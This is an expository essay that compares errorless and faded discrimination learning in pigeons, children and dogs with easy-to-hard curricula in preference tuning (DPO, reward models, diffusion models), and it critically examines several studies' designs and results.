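*Errorless learning in newborn chicks* (Robinson, Foster and Bridges, 1976) reports that, by the usual convention, a bird counts as "errorless" even if it pecks at the S− up to 40 times. The researchers tried a version of Terrace's method on nine newly hatched chicks, which had had little chance to learn from mistakes elsewhere. For six of them, the green light grew brighter in small steps, and all six stayed within that limit. The other three saw green at full intensity from the start and pecked at it more than five times as often.

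The method is harder to reproduce than this suggests. The same paper reports that only 9 of 61 pigeons in another laboratory became errorless with fading, even though the experimenters there had unpublished details of the procedure from Terrace.

### Moving from colours to lines

Terrace's second experiment, *Errorless transfer of a discrimination across two continua* (1963), started with pigeons that had learned red against green without errors. The new task was a vertical line against a horizontal one, which is harder for pigeons. Terrace laid the vertical line over the red background and the horizontal line over the green one, then gradually faded out the colours. These birds learned to tell the lines apart with almost no errors.

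Other birds saw the lines over the colours for a while before the colours disappeared all at once, and still others went straight from colours to lines. Both groups made errors, so showing the old and new stimuli together was not enough to prevent errors. As long as the colours are bright, a bird can get everything right by colour alone and doesn't need to learn anything about the lines.

The two experiments fade different things. In the first, the S− starts out weak and grows stronger while the S+ stays the same. In the second, both stimuli carry an extra cue, which the experimenter gradually removes. A preference dataset whose rejected answers progress from gibberish to plausible mistakes resembles the first experiment. One that starts with a warning label on every bad answer and then makes the labels fainter would resemble the second.

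### Does the bird learn anything about the S−?

Terrace thought that errorless learning produced a different kind of knowledge. The birds that had learned with errors behaved emotionally when the S− appeared, flapping their wings and stamping their feet, and they sometimes pecked at it in bursts. They also pecked faster at the S+ than before, although its reward had not changed, an effect called behavioural contrast. Terrace saw none of this in the errorless birds and concluded that the S− had remained neutral for them.

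One can test that conclusion by showing a bird a range of colours and counting its pecks at each. If the bird has learned to hold back from green in particular, which psychologists call inhibition, a plot of pecks against colour should be lowest at green and rise on either side. If green is neutral, the curve should be flat. Terrace found flat curves in birds that had learned without errors.

Karpicke and Hearst (1975), in *Inhibitory control and errorless discrimination learning*, argue that the flat curves came from the way Terrace ran the test. Terrace gave the birds no food during it, so they pecked too little at every colour for the curves to show a dip. Karpicke and Hearst trained pigeons by Terrace's method, with a white S+ and a red or green S−, but gave food occasionally during the test to keep the birds pecking. Most of the errorless birds pecked least at the colour of the S−.

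Only 9 of 61 pigeons in their laboratory became errorless, so "most" refers to a handful of birds. Still, the floor effect explains the flat curves well, and a dip is hard to explain if the S− is neutral. Karpicke and Hearst suggest that the negative correlation between the stimulus and food is what matters. A bird can apparently learn that green means no food without pecking at green.

The other by-products also appeared with errorless training. Kodera and Rilling re-examined behavioural contrast and found it in pigeons that had made few errors. Rilling and Caplan had already seen aggression during errorless training in 1973. Errorless learning seems to reduce some of the side effects of ordinary training, but the evidence contradicts the claim that it avoids them altogether.

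### When the rule changes

The most striking drawback of errorless learning appears when the experimenter swaps the S+ and the S−. In *Discrimination Reversal Following Learning Without "Errors"* (Marsh and Johnson, 1968), pigeons learned a discrimination by Terrace's method and then faced this reversal. They stopped pecking the old S+ about as readily as a control group did. But most of them never learned the new task, because in five days they never pecked the old S− and so could not discover that pecking it now produced food.

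A smaller experiment, *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, had a milder result. It compared three pigeons trained gradually, two of which were errorless, with three trained in the ordinary way. After the reversal, the two groups pecked at the new S− at about the same rate, except for one gradually trained bird that took much longer. The abstract concludes that errorless learning makes responding to the old S− develop more slowly, but one bird is weak evidence for that.

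Children did not have this trouble. Robinson and Storm (1978), in *Effects of error and errorless discrimination acquisition on reversal learning*, taught 18 first-graders to choose between red and green, then reversed which colour was correct for 30 trials, then reversed it again. One group learned by trial and error, one through a graded procedure, and one from spoken instructions. The children given graded training or instructions made fewer errors than the trial-and-error group in both the original task and the reversals.

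The difference between tasks may matter more here than the difference between species. The children saw both colours on every trial, so a child who gave up on red had to choose green and found out at once that green was now correct. A pigeon that gave up on red could do nothing instead, and so not find this out.

Terrace himself came to doubt that learners should be spared every mistake. *Time* magazine reported his criticism of teaching machines designed to prevent all errors. He argued that students who use them don't learn to cope with making a mistake, or with doing the right thing and getting no reward.

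### What errors do to the learner

The best human evidence for fading is *The effectiveness of fading in programming a simultaneous form discrimination* (Sidman and Stoddard, 1967). Children with intellectual disabilities had to tell a circle from an ellipse. Ten children followed a program that started with a bright panel against a dark one, moved to a panel with a shape against a panel without one, and ended with the circle against the ellipse, with fading between the stages. Another nine had only the final task, with rewards for correct choices. Seven of the ten children in the program learned the final task, compared with one of the nine who went straight to it. A difference that large would occur by chance alone about one time in fifty.

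Sidman and Stoddard then let the eight children who had failed try to learn the middle stage, shape against no shape, by trial and error. Six learned it, but only three of those six could then tell the circle from the ellipse. In the program group, all seven children who had learned the middle stage then learned the final task through fading, with fewer errors than any of those three.

An easy intermediate task therefore helped somewhat without fading, and helped more with it. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the six children had already spent many trials failing at the circle and the ellipse. According to Sidman and Stoddard, children who failed had adopted patterns of responding that interfered with learning. This could happen because a child who always chooses the left panel is right half the time, and an occasional reward can keep such a habit going.

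In *The effects of errors on children's performance on a circle-ellipse discrimination* (Stoddard and Sidman, 1967), the same two researchers produced such habits on purpose. All the children first learned to tell a circle from fairly flat ellipses. The control group then moved gradually to rounder ellipses, one step forward after a correct choice and back after errors. These children made few mistakes until they neared the limit of what they could tell apart, and then fell into systematic error patterns. The experimental group started with ellipses too round for them to tell from a circle. They made many errors, which moved them back through easier and easier ellipses.

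Most of them eventually dropped their habits and began to choose correctly. They then progressed to ellipses much rounder than those at which they had begun to succeed, so they had been failing at contrasts they could see while the task was getting easier. The trials on indistinguishable shapes had taught them habits, and they needed a much easier contrast to break them. This is evidence against starting with contrasts the learner cannot perceive, but it is little evidence about contrasts that are merely hard.

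### Fewer errors and a gradual contrast are different things

Terrace's method both reduces the learner's errors and narrows the contrast gradually. Either change could produce the benefits, and each can occur without the other.

In *Comparing trial-and-error to errorless learning procedures in training pet dogs*, Handley, Hazel and colleagues (2023) introduced the contrast gradually, but the dogs still made many errors. The dogs had to touch a blue or yellow disc with their noses. Four dogs saw the S+ alone at first, and then with the S− at 20% brightness, which rose to full brightness over the remaining fading sessions. Four others started with both discs at full brightness. Three of the four dogs trained with fading learned the task, compared with one of the other four.

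Once both discs were at full brightness, the dogs trained with fading chose wrongly on 41.6% of trials, and the dogs trained without it on 36.0%. The groups differed more in how often they made no choice, which was on 3.2% of trials with fading and 22.8% without. When they did choose, the dogs with fading were right 57% of the time and the others 53%. The dogs with fading also showed fewer signs of frustration, such as whining or retreating, with 1.6 per session against 8.8. Fading seems to have kept these dogs willing to work more than it improved their choices.

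This is weak evidence. Even if fading made no difference, the four successes would split three to one or more unevenly, in either direction, about half the time. The statistical tests also treat 51 sessions from eight dogs as independent, and the dogs with fading had 50 extra trials before the count began. Handley and colleagues suspect that their five fading sessions were too few, compared with Terrace's 13 steps. They also argue that "errorless learning" should refer to a procedure that makes errors less likely, whether or not it eliminates them. This definition is sensible because an experimenter who counted only the errorless animals would be selecting those for which the method worked.

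Instructions can reduce errors without any gradual contrast, as they did for the first-graders who were simply told what to do. Handley and colleagues describe another example, a 2010 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which 30 students learned a route through a maze on paper. Students who followed instructions made fewer errors during practice than those who used trial and error, but the trial-and-error group was significantly faster when both groups had to find their way through a new maze. The errors may have been useful practice at searching. A colour discrimination requires less searching, so the result may not carry over.

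### What counts as an error in preference tuning?

In Terrace's experiments, an error is something the learner does. During DPO on stored pairs, the model doesn't produce either answer, so in that narrow sense it makes no errors.

But the rejected answer takes part in every update, and at full strength from the first. Compare this with training on a model's own samples, as in the reinforcement-learning step of InstructGPT. If one leaves out the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, the average update there follows

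$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \bar r\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The first factor is the probability that the model gives the answer. If that is one in a billion, the answer almost never turns up and contributes next to nothing, much as a bird that never pecks at green has no pecks to unlearn. The DPO gradient has no such factor, and its starting weight of 0.5 is the same whether the model would produce the rejected answer half the time or once in a billion attempts.

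So sampling from the model is closer to trial and error, because the model produces an answer and a low score makes similar answers less likely. DPO on stored pairs trains against the rejected answer whether or not the model was likely to produce it, which is more like pushing a pigeon's head away from the green key on every trial.

A natural counterpart to Terrace's error is a pair that the model ranks wrongly, which in DPO means a pair with a negative implicit margin. DPO gives these pairs more weight, so it concentrates on errors, whereas Terrace tried to prevent them. However, the margin measures change relative to the reference model, so its sign may not match which answer the model is more likely to write. Suppose the reference model makes the chosen answer 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one, and the model in training makes it 500 times as likely. The margin is negative, at $\beta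 \ln 0.5$, even though the model still strongly favours the better answer. In another pair, the rejected answer is 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model and 100 times as likely under the model in training. That margin is positive, at $\beta \ln 10$, although the model still strongly favours the worse answer.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the weights of these two pairs are 0.52 and 0.44, and the pair that the model would get right in practice has the larger weight. To count errors during preference tuning, one therefore has to specify whether an error is a bad answer that the model writes, a rejected answer with a higher probability than the chosen one, or a negative margin.

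The timing of the S− also has a counterpart in preference learning. Models usually go through SFT, which uses only good answers, before training introduces rejected ones. This resembles Terrace's late condition, in which birds that had practised on red alone went on to peck at green. Similarly, raising the probability of a good answer can also raise that of a bad answer that shares most of its wording. Terrace's result would favour introducing rejected answers earlier, but it comes from pigeons with one key and one response, so it is more a reason to run the experiment on a language model than to expect a particular outcome.

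The reversal finding carries over to training on a model's own samples, but not to training on stored pairs. Suppose training has reduced the probability of some kind of answer to one in 100,000, and the developers then change the reward to favour it. In 10,000 samples, there is only about a one in ten chance that the model produces it at all. Like Marsh and Johnson's pigeons, the model can't be rewarded for a response it never makes. Stored pairs avoid this problem because the dataset supplies the answer whether or not the model would have produced it.

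Preference tuning experiments could also separate the effect of errors from that of gradual contrasts more cleanly than pigeon experiments. Presenting pairs in random order and skipping those with negative margins would reduce errors without making the contrast gradual. Another schedule could move from easy to subtle pairs but use, at each stage, the ones the model currently ranks wrongly, so that it still makes many errors. If this second schedule worked as well as an ordinary easy-to-hard curriculum, the curriculum's benefit would probably not come from avoiding errors.

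## Easy pairs first in preference tuning

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced Curri-DPO in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, and they believe it was the first curriculum for DPO. They cite a history of B. F. Skinner's discovery of shaping, in which a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to a target action. But their method is more like fading, because the contrast between two given answers shrinks while the task stays the same.

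Curri-DPO needs prompts with four rated answers, from R1 (the best) to R4 (the worst). R1 is always the chosen answer. The model trains on R1 against R4, then R1 against R3, and finally R1 against R2, so a "hard" pair here is one with a small quality gap. After each stage, a copy of the newly trained model replaces the reference model.

In the main experiment, Pattnaik and colleagues trained the SFT version of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts with ratings from GPT-4. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10. The other columns give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the SFT model, with ties counting half.

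| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 against R4 only | 7.08 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| R1 against R2 only | 6.84 | 88.1 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| all three pairs, shuffled | 6.91 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| three stages, same reference | 6.94 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| three stages, updated reference | 7.43 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |

Training only on the pairs with the largest gap (R1 against R4) improved the model more than training only on those with the smallest. Adding the closer pairs in shuffled order gave worse results than using R1 against R4 alone. Presenting the same three pairs in stages instead of shuffling them raised the score by 6.9 points on WizardLM and 3.9 on UltraFeedback but hardly changed the other two scores. Also updating the reference model improved all four scores, three of them by more than the staging had.

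Results were similar with Mistral-7B and human ratings from the OpenAssistant dataset. There, the stages helped on two tests and hurt on two, while updating the reference model raised the WizardLM win rate from 68.0% to 81.8%. Pattnaik and colleagues also sorted the Zephyr pairs by a model-relative measure of difficulty, the difference between the log-probabilities the reference model gives the two answers. With this sorting, updating the reference model improved the three win rates but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01.

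Pattnaik and colleagues also trained on all three pairs in a single pass with a fixed reference model, and the win rates were lower than those of the shuffled pool. This run doesn't show whether order helps without separate stages, because they describe its pairs as ordered in one place and as randomly batched in another.

### What a new reference model changes

Updating the reference model has effects unrelated to difficulty. It makes the policy and the reference identical again, as they were at the start of training, so every implicit margin returns to 0 and every gradient weight to 0.5. For a pair that had reached a margin of 2, the weight becomes about four times as large.

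The update also loosens the drift penalty. If three stages in a row used the same reward $r$ and each reached its best policy, the formula from which DPO starts would give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_3 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,e^{3r/\beta}$$

A single run with a third of the penalty, $\beta/3$, has the same best policy as these three stages. Real training stops short of the best policy, and the pairs differ between stages, so the two are only roughly equivalent. But a three-stage curriculum could beat ordinary DPO simply because it lets the model move further from its starting point.

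A fair comparison therefore needs a run with the same number of updates but the pairs in random order, or a one-stage run with a lower $\beta$. Pattnaik and colleagues did not compare Curri-DPO with either.

### Order, pacing and updates in safety training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) came closer to separating these effects in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. Their method, Staged-Competence, is meant to train models to refuse harmful requests, including kinds that were rare in training.

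They started with 92,840 pairs from two public datasets and kept only the 10,931 in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. In one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because the label marks only the safer of two answers. In the other, HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. The three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi-1.5 9B, were versions without their original safeguards, so they had to learn safe behaviour from these pairs.

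To score a pair's difficulty, Kumar and colleagues let the untrained model answer the prompt once. A small embedding model then turns this answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into vectors $\hat e$, $e^+$ and $e^-$ of length 1. The score is

$$a = \cos(\hat e, e^+) - \cos(\hat e, e^-)$$

A high score means the model's answer is already close to the safe answer, so the pair counts as easy. A negative score means the model's answer is closer to the unsafe one. This is a form of model-relative difficulty, but it depends on what the model writes rather than how it ranks the two answers.

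The score does not measure how alike the two answers are. Suppose a prompt asks for a phishing email, the safe answer refuses, the unsafe answer contains the email, and the model writes a similar email. If the model's answer has a cosine of 0.30 with the safe answer and 0.85 with the unsafe one, the score is −0.55 and the pair comes late in the curriculum, although the two answers are easy to tell apart. Near-identical answers have almost the same vector, and the size of the score cannot exceed the distance between $e^+$ and $e^-$, so such pairs always score close to zero. For a model that complies with most harmful requests, a score of zero may even count as fairly easy. The curriculum therefore provides little evidence about when to introduce near-identical pairs.

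The pacing comes from a 2019 method for machine translation. Only a certain share of the pairs, starting with the easiest, is available at each step:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps, and $c_0 = 0.01$ the share at the start. The easiest half of the pairs is available after a quarter of the steps, 71% after half of them, and 87% after three quarters. New pairs thus arrive more and more slowly.

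This schedule changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when. If batches come uniformly from the available pool, a pair at difficulty rank $d$, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, is drawn about $2(1-d)$ times as often as the average pair. The easiest third of the pairs then supplies 56% of the training examples and the hardest third 11%. Showing hard pairs so rarely is a mild form of leaving them out, which Selective DPO and MixDPO test more directly.

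Staged-Competence divides the sorted pairs into three equal groups and applies the schedule within each group. The trained model becomes the new reference after each of the first two stages. Kumar and colleagues compared this with standard DPO and three partial versions. Sequential goes through the pairs from easy to hard in one stage, and Sqrt-Competence applies the square-root schedule to the whole dataset. The Curri-DPO version uses three stages with reference updates but shuffles the pairs within each stage. It also uses the new difficulty score instead of ranked answers.

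The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts, averaged over three benchmarks and three training runs.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sequential | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Sqrt-Competence | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

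Sequential is the cleanest test of order because it has a fixed reference and no schedule that favours easy pairs. It reduced harmful answers on every model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. On Qwen, however, the reductions were smaller than the spread between training runs.

Pacing appears to add another 5.4 points, but almost all of this comes from Qwen. On the other two models, Sequential averages about 11.8% and Sqrt-Competence about 11.5%, and on Llama the paced version was slightly worse. These results are not enough to conclude that the square-root schedule is generally better than a simple sorted order.

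Reference updates cannot explain most of the improvement, because Sqrt-Competence achieved about 9.6 of the 13.6 points with a fixed reference. The further drop from 13.9% to 9.9% could come from the updates, but Staged-Competence also spends a third of its training steps on the hardest third of the pairs, which make up only 11% of the examples in Sqrt-Competence training.

The updates have a clearer effect on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The two methods with updates ranked 0.9 to 3.1 points more of these pairs correctly than standard DPO, while the two without updates stayed within half a point of it. Kumar and colleagues also found that the average log-probability gap between the safe and unsafe answers grew to about 2.5 times that of standard DPO, with a jump at each stage boundary. They attribute the jumps to the new signal from harder pairs, but the updates could also cause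 them by returning every gradient weight to 0.5. Kumar and colleagues did not include a run with updates between three random groups, which would have distinguished these explanations, or a run from hard to easy.

The improvement extended to topics with few training examples. For categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, and for the more common categories it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare categories, but both rates fell by about three quarters, which looks more like a general improvement than a special benefit for rare topics.

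General knowledge declined slightly, with scores on the MMLU test falling by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The models still almost never refused harmless requests, and they resisted attempts to provoke harmful answers better than models trained with standard DPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 93% of a sample of 200. In 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed a harmful answer, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat higher for every method.

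The benefit varied a lot with the data. In single runs on Qwen, Staged-Competence produced 4.0% harmful answers with all the pairs, 16.1% with three quarters of them, and 46.0% with half. Standard DPO with all the pairs did better than that last result, at 32.9%. On Llama, half the data was enough to beat standard DPO. In another test with 45,175 noisier pairs from a different source, the curriculum reduced harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama.

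### Hard prompts as well as hard pairs

A pair can also be difficult because of its prompt. Two answers to a question about an advanced proof may differ greatly in quality and still be hard for a model to learn from. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts pairs by both the difficulty of the prompt and how much the answers differ in quality.

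The first dimension is prompt complexity. A model writes ten answers to a prompt, and another model, Llama 2 7B, calculates how predictable each one is. A prompt counts as more complex when these values vary more. The measure correlates at 0.68 with human ratings of complexity, but at only 0.31 with prompt length. The second dimension, pair distinguishability, is the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers, so a hard pair in this sense has a small quality gap. The two measures are almost independent, with a correlation of 0.12 on UltraFeedback.

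Li and colleagues divide each dimension into thirds, which produces a grid of nine cells, and compare four orders for going through it. The prompt-first order goes through all three levels of pair difficulty for the simplest prompts before moving to more complex ones. The pair-first order finishes the clearest pairs, from simple to complex prompts, before moving to closer ones. The other two orders sort the cells by the sum of their two difficulty ranks, lowest first, and so move diagonally across the grid. In a tie, one takes the simpler prompts first and the other takes the clearer pairs first.

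They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with five random seeds. Arena-Hard, the second test in the table, uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge responses to difficult user requests.

| Order | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 |
| nine random stages | 8.08 | 34.5 |
| prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9 |
| pair distinguishability only | 8.28 | 38.5 |
| prompt-first | 8.35 | 39.2 |
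| pair-first | 8.32 | 38.8 |
| diagonal, simpler prompts first | 8.42 | 40.5 |
| diagonal, clearer pairs first | 8.48 | 41.2 |

The random stages serve as a control for the effect of ordering. All the curricula in the table, including the random one, replace the reference model whenever the policy has drifted from it by more than a set amount. The random version still did slightly worse than standard DPO, so in this setting stages and reference updates did not help without a meaningful order. The control is imperfect because drift triggers the updates, so an ordered run may have had more or fewer of them than a random one. Li and colleagues do not report the number of updates, and they did not test a hard-to-easy order.

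Sorting by prompt complexity alone had little effect, but it helped when combined with the quality gap. On OpenAssistant with Qwen2.5 7B, the diagonal orders again beat the other two, though this time the version that breaks ties in favour of simpler prompts did best. An adaptive version, which at each stage picks the cell where the validation loss is falling fastest, raised the UltraFeedback scores slightly further, to 8.52 and 41.8. It visited the cells in an order similar to that of the best diagonal version, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

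Li and colleagues attribute these results to the variance of the DPO gradient, or how much updates differ from one pair to the next. They argue that close pairs have margins near zero, so their gradient weights vary widely between 0 and 1. This seems wrong, because a margin near zero gives a weight near 0.5. However, the experiment doesn't depend on the explanation. In a blind comparison on 300 prompts, three annotators preferred the curriculum's answer in 58.3% of cases and standard DPO's in 27.0%.

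### Image generation with a fixed reference

An image generator can produce hundreds of candidates for the same prompt, so researchers can form pairs with almost any quality gap. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) did this in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, using diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps, and consistency models, which need only a few. They call their method Curriculum DPO.

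For two of their datasets, they generated 500 images per prompt. A reward model scored each image for its match to the prompt, its visual appeal or its likely popularity with people. Training started with pairs whose scores were far apart and added closer pairs later, so "hard" again means a small quality gap. The reasoning resembles the attention account of the easy-to-hard effect. The generator should learn the coarse features behind a preference from obvious pairs, then the finer ones from closer pairs.

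Training began with the easiest of five groups of pairs and added another group after every 400 steps. After step 1,600, the generator trained on all five groups for the remaining 8,400 steps. Adding the groups therefore took up only 16% of training, and the easy pairs remained in use throughout. The reference model stayed fixed during training, so resetting it cannot account for the gains.

Curriculum DPO had the best average score in all twelve combinations of two generators, two datasets and three reward models, though some of its advantages over ordinary DPO were small. On the first dataset, the consistency model's visual appeal score was 6.05 before tuning, 6.47 after ordinary DPO and 6.64 after Curriculum DPO. Its scores for matching the prompt were 0.724, 0.750 and 0.755. The same reward models supplied both the training pairs and the final scores, so these figures show how well each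 method optimized for the reward models. Nine people also rated the images from 1 to 5. They gave Curriculum DPO 3.44 and ordinary DPO 2.85 for how well the consistency model's images matched the prompt. The raters were collaborators, relatives and friends of the researchers, but they saw the images in random order without the names of the methods.

Croitoru and colleagues say they also drop pairs whose score gap falls below a minimum, so that the generator does not learn from noise or from the reward model's biases. If ordinary DPO trained on the closest pairs and Curriculum DPO did not, part of the gain could come from leaving those pairs out. They do not give the minimum, and their formal description of the algorithm sets the lower limit of the last group to zero. They also did not try a hard-to-easy order.

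Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) extended Curriculum DPO in *Curriculum-DPO++* by increasing the generator's capacity as the pairs get harder. They were concerned that a model with many trainable parameters would overfit the easy pairs early on, so they first train only the innermost layers and unlock the outer ones later. They also gradually enlarge the small matrices that they train inside each layer. *Curriculum-DPO++* outperformed Curriculum DPO across nine benchmarks, but because order and capacity change together, the improvement is not evidence about order alone.

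Croitoru and colleagues also offer a way to build pairs without a reward model. They generate the chosen image from the full prompt and the rejected image with part of the prompt's internal representation masked. The more of the representation is masked, the easier the pair. A hard pair made this way probably has both a small quality gap and two similar images.

### Reward models and the last stage of training

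The largest measured effect of order comes from reward models, which have no reference model to update. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on feedback from AI models instead of people, as part of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A language model then learned from the reward model's scores, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the base model's.

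The researchers control the quality gap by varying how they generate the answers. For the easiest pairs, they prompt a model once for a good answer and once for a bad one. Intermediate pairs combine one of these guided answers with an ordinary sample, and the hardest pairs consist of two ordinary samples. Only the hardest pairs need a label from another model. For the rest, the researchers infer from the prompts which answer should be better. That inference was wrong for 11 to 15% of the intermediate pairs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but for at most 3.4% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

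The curriculum has four equal stages: the easiest pairs, then ordinary answers against bad ones, then good answers against ordinary ones, and finally pairs of ordinary answers. Lin and colleagues also tried the stages in reverse order and in random order. The table gives the win rate against the base model, averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation tasks.

| Reward model training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
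|---|---|---|
| four stages, easy to hard | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| four stages, random order | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| four stages, hard to easy | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| only the hardest pairs, shuffled | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| only the easiest pairs | 82.3 | 84.7 |

Easy-to-hard order beat hard-to-easy order by about 12 points with the same kinds of pairs. But the random version shuffled only the order of the stages, so each stage still contained one type of pair. A reward model trained on all four types mixed together might have done better than the random version. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that some of the difference reflects harm from a bad order of stages rather than a benefit from a good one.

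Other results by Lin and colleagues suggest a smaller effect when the comparison is with training on a proper mixture. They took pairs of ordinary answers and sorted them by the score gap from the reward model being trained, largest first. This raised the average win rate over shuffled training from 83.0% to 87.7% on Gemma and from 87.7% to 90.0% on Llama. When they used a separate, larger reward model to sort the pairs, Gemma still improved to 87.0%, but Llama fell slightly, also to 87.0%. Sorting by the model's own scores may work better than sorting by another model's, but these differences are small enough that the result needs repeating.

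Of the other DPO and image studies above, only the one by Pattnaik and colleagues reports a reversed curriculum. They used Tulu 13B, a larger model than in their main experiments. The first column gives scores out of 10, and the rest give win rates in percent.

| Tulu 13B | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 against R4 only | 7.00 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| easy to hard | 7.05 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 69.4 |
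| hard to easy | 6.98 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 66.1 |

All four scores favour the easy-to-hard order, as the birdsong experiment did. The evidence is weaker than four scores might imply, since Vicuna has only 80 questions and its five-point difference amounts to four questions. But the two orders use the same pairs, so this comparison is more informative about order than the one between Curri-DPO and a single set of pairs.

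Reversing a curriculum changes both the beginning and the end of training, a problem that Edmunds and colleagues noted in experiments with people. The end could matter especially for reward models, which may simply be better at judging the kind of answers they were trained on last. Easy-to-hard training finishes on the hardest pairs, whose answers are much like the ordinary samples that the language model produces at the start of reinforcement learning. Hard-to-easy training finishes on answers from prompts that asked for very good or very bad behaviour.

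To test whether the easy start causes the gain, one could keep the last stage the same and shuffle the pairs from the first three. If that worked as well as the full curriculum, the easy start would not be responsible. With DPO, both runs would also need identical reference updates.

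## The case for minimal contrasts from the start

Easy-to-hard curricula usually begin with pairs of answers far apart in quality, and such answers tend to differ in many other ways too. Suppose a prompt asks for a story that ends with a particular sentence. One answer retells *Little Red Riding Hood* and ends with the sentence, while the other retells *Hansel and Gretel* and leaves it out. The label marks the first as better, but a learner can't tell from this pair whether the ending, the story or the style made the difference. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *SPaR*, want both answers to tell the same story and differ only in the ending.

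Working out which feature led to the label is a credit assignment problem. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that every irrelevant difference makes this problem harder, so the two answers should differ in as few ways as possible.

In a simplified model of DPO, irrelevant differences average out over many pairs only if they favour the chosen and rejected answers equally often. Suppose the language model's preference between two answers is a weighted sum of their differences in features such as accuracy, length and number of emojis. The first update then changes each weight in proportion to the average difference between the chosen and rejected answers on that feature. If accuracy always favours the chosen answer by 1, its average is 1. A single pair changes the weight of an irrelevant feature just as much if that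 feature also differs by 1, but if the direction is random, the average over 10,000 pairs shrinks to about 0.01. If length differs by 1 and the chosen answer is longer in 70% of the pairs, however, the average for length is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't reduce it.

Random differences therefore mostly slow learning down, while differences that correlate with the label teach the model something wrong. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) try to counter the second problem by adding pairs of equally good answers. For reward models, researchers also use counterfactual pairs, which change one attribute at a time. A minimal contrast avoids both problems because the irrelevant features are the same in both answers.

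### Letters, stories and misspelled words

Cheng and colleagues tested the argument on two small tasks. In one, a model had to write a given number of letters, such as twelve a's, in upper or lower case. The rejected answers were always in lower case. When the chosen answers were in upper case, the model quickly learned to write capitals but improved less at writing the right number of letters than when both answers were in lower case.

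In the other task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence, and each rejected answer lacked one of them. Training helped when the chosen answer told the same story as the rejected one, but made the model worse when the chosen answer told a different story. The simplified model predicts that random differences in plot only slow learning, so the chosen stories may also have differed from the rejected ones in some systematic way.

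In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in images when training the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to spell words correctly. For each training pair, another generator drew two panels with the same background, one with the right word and one with a misspelling, such as "TASTE" and "TASTN". Training on 300 of these pairs lowered the word error rate on new prompts from 72% to 65%, whereas DPO on pairs with varying backgrounds raised it to 74%. The shared background nearly cancels out of the update, as the shared opening of two texts does. When backgrounds vary, their thousands of random differences are also unlikely to average out over only 300 pairs.

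### CLAIR

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues applied the argument to ordinary chat data. In their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), the model being trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more appealing with as few changes as possible. The revision is used as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, so no judge has to compare them.

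In their example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama 3 8B counted two. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number and kept the outline of the answer, but also added a remark about the city's fame for food. So even this pair differs in a way unrelated to the mistake.

The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- **CLAIR:** GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answer.
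- **On-policy judge:** Llama wrote two answers, and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one.
- **Off-policy judge:** Other models wrote both answers, and UltraFeedback supplied the judgements.
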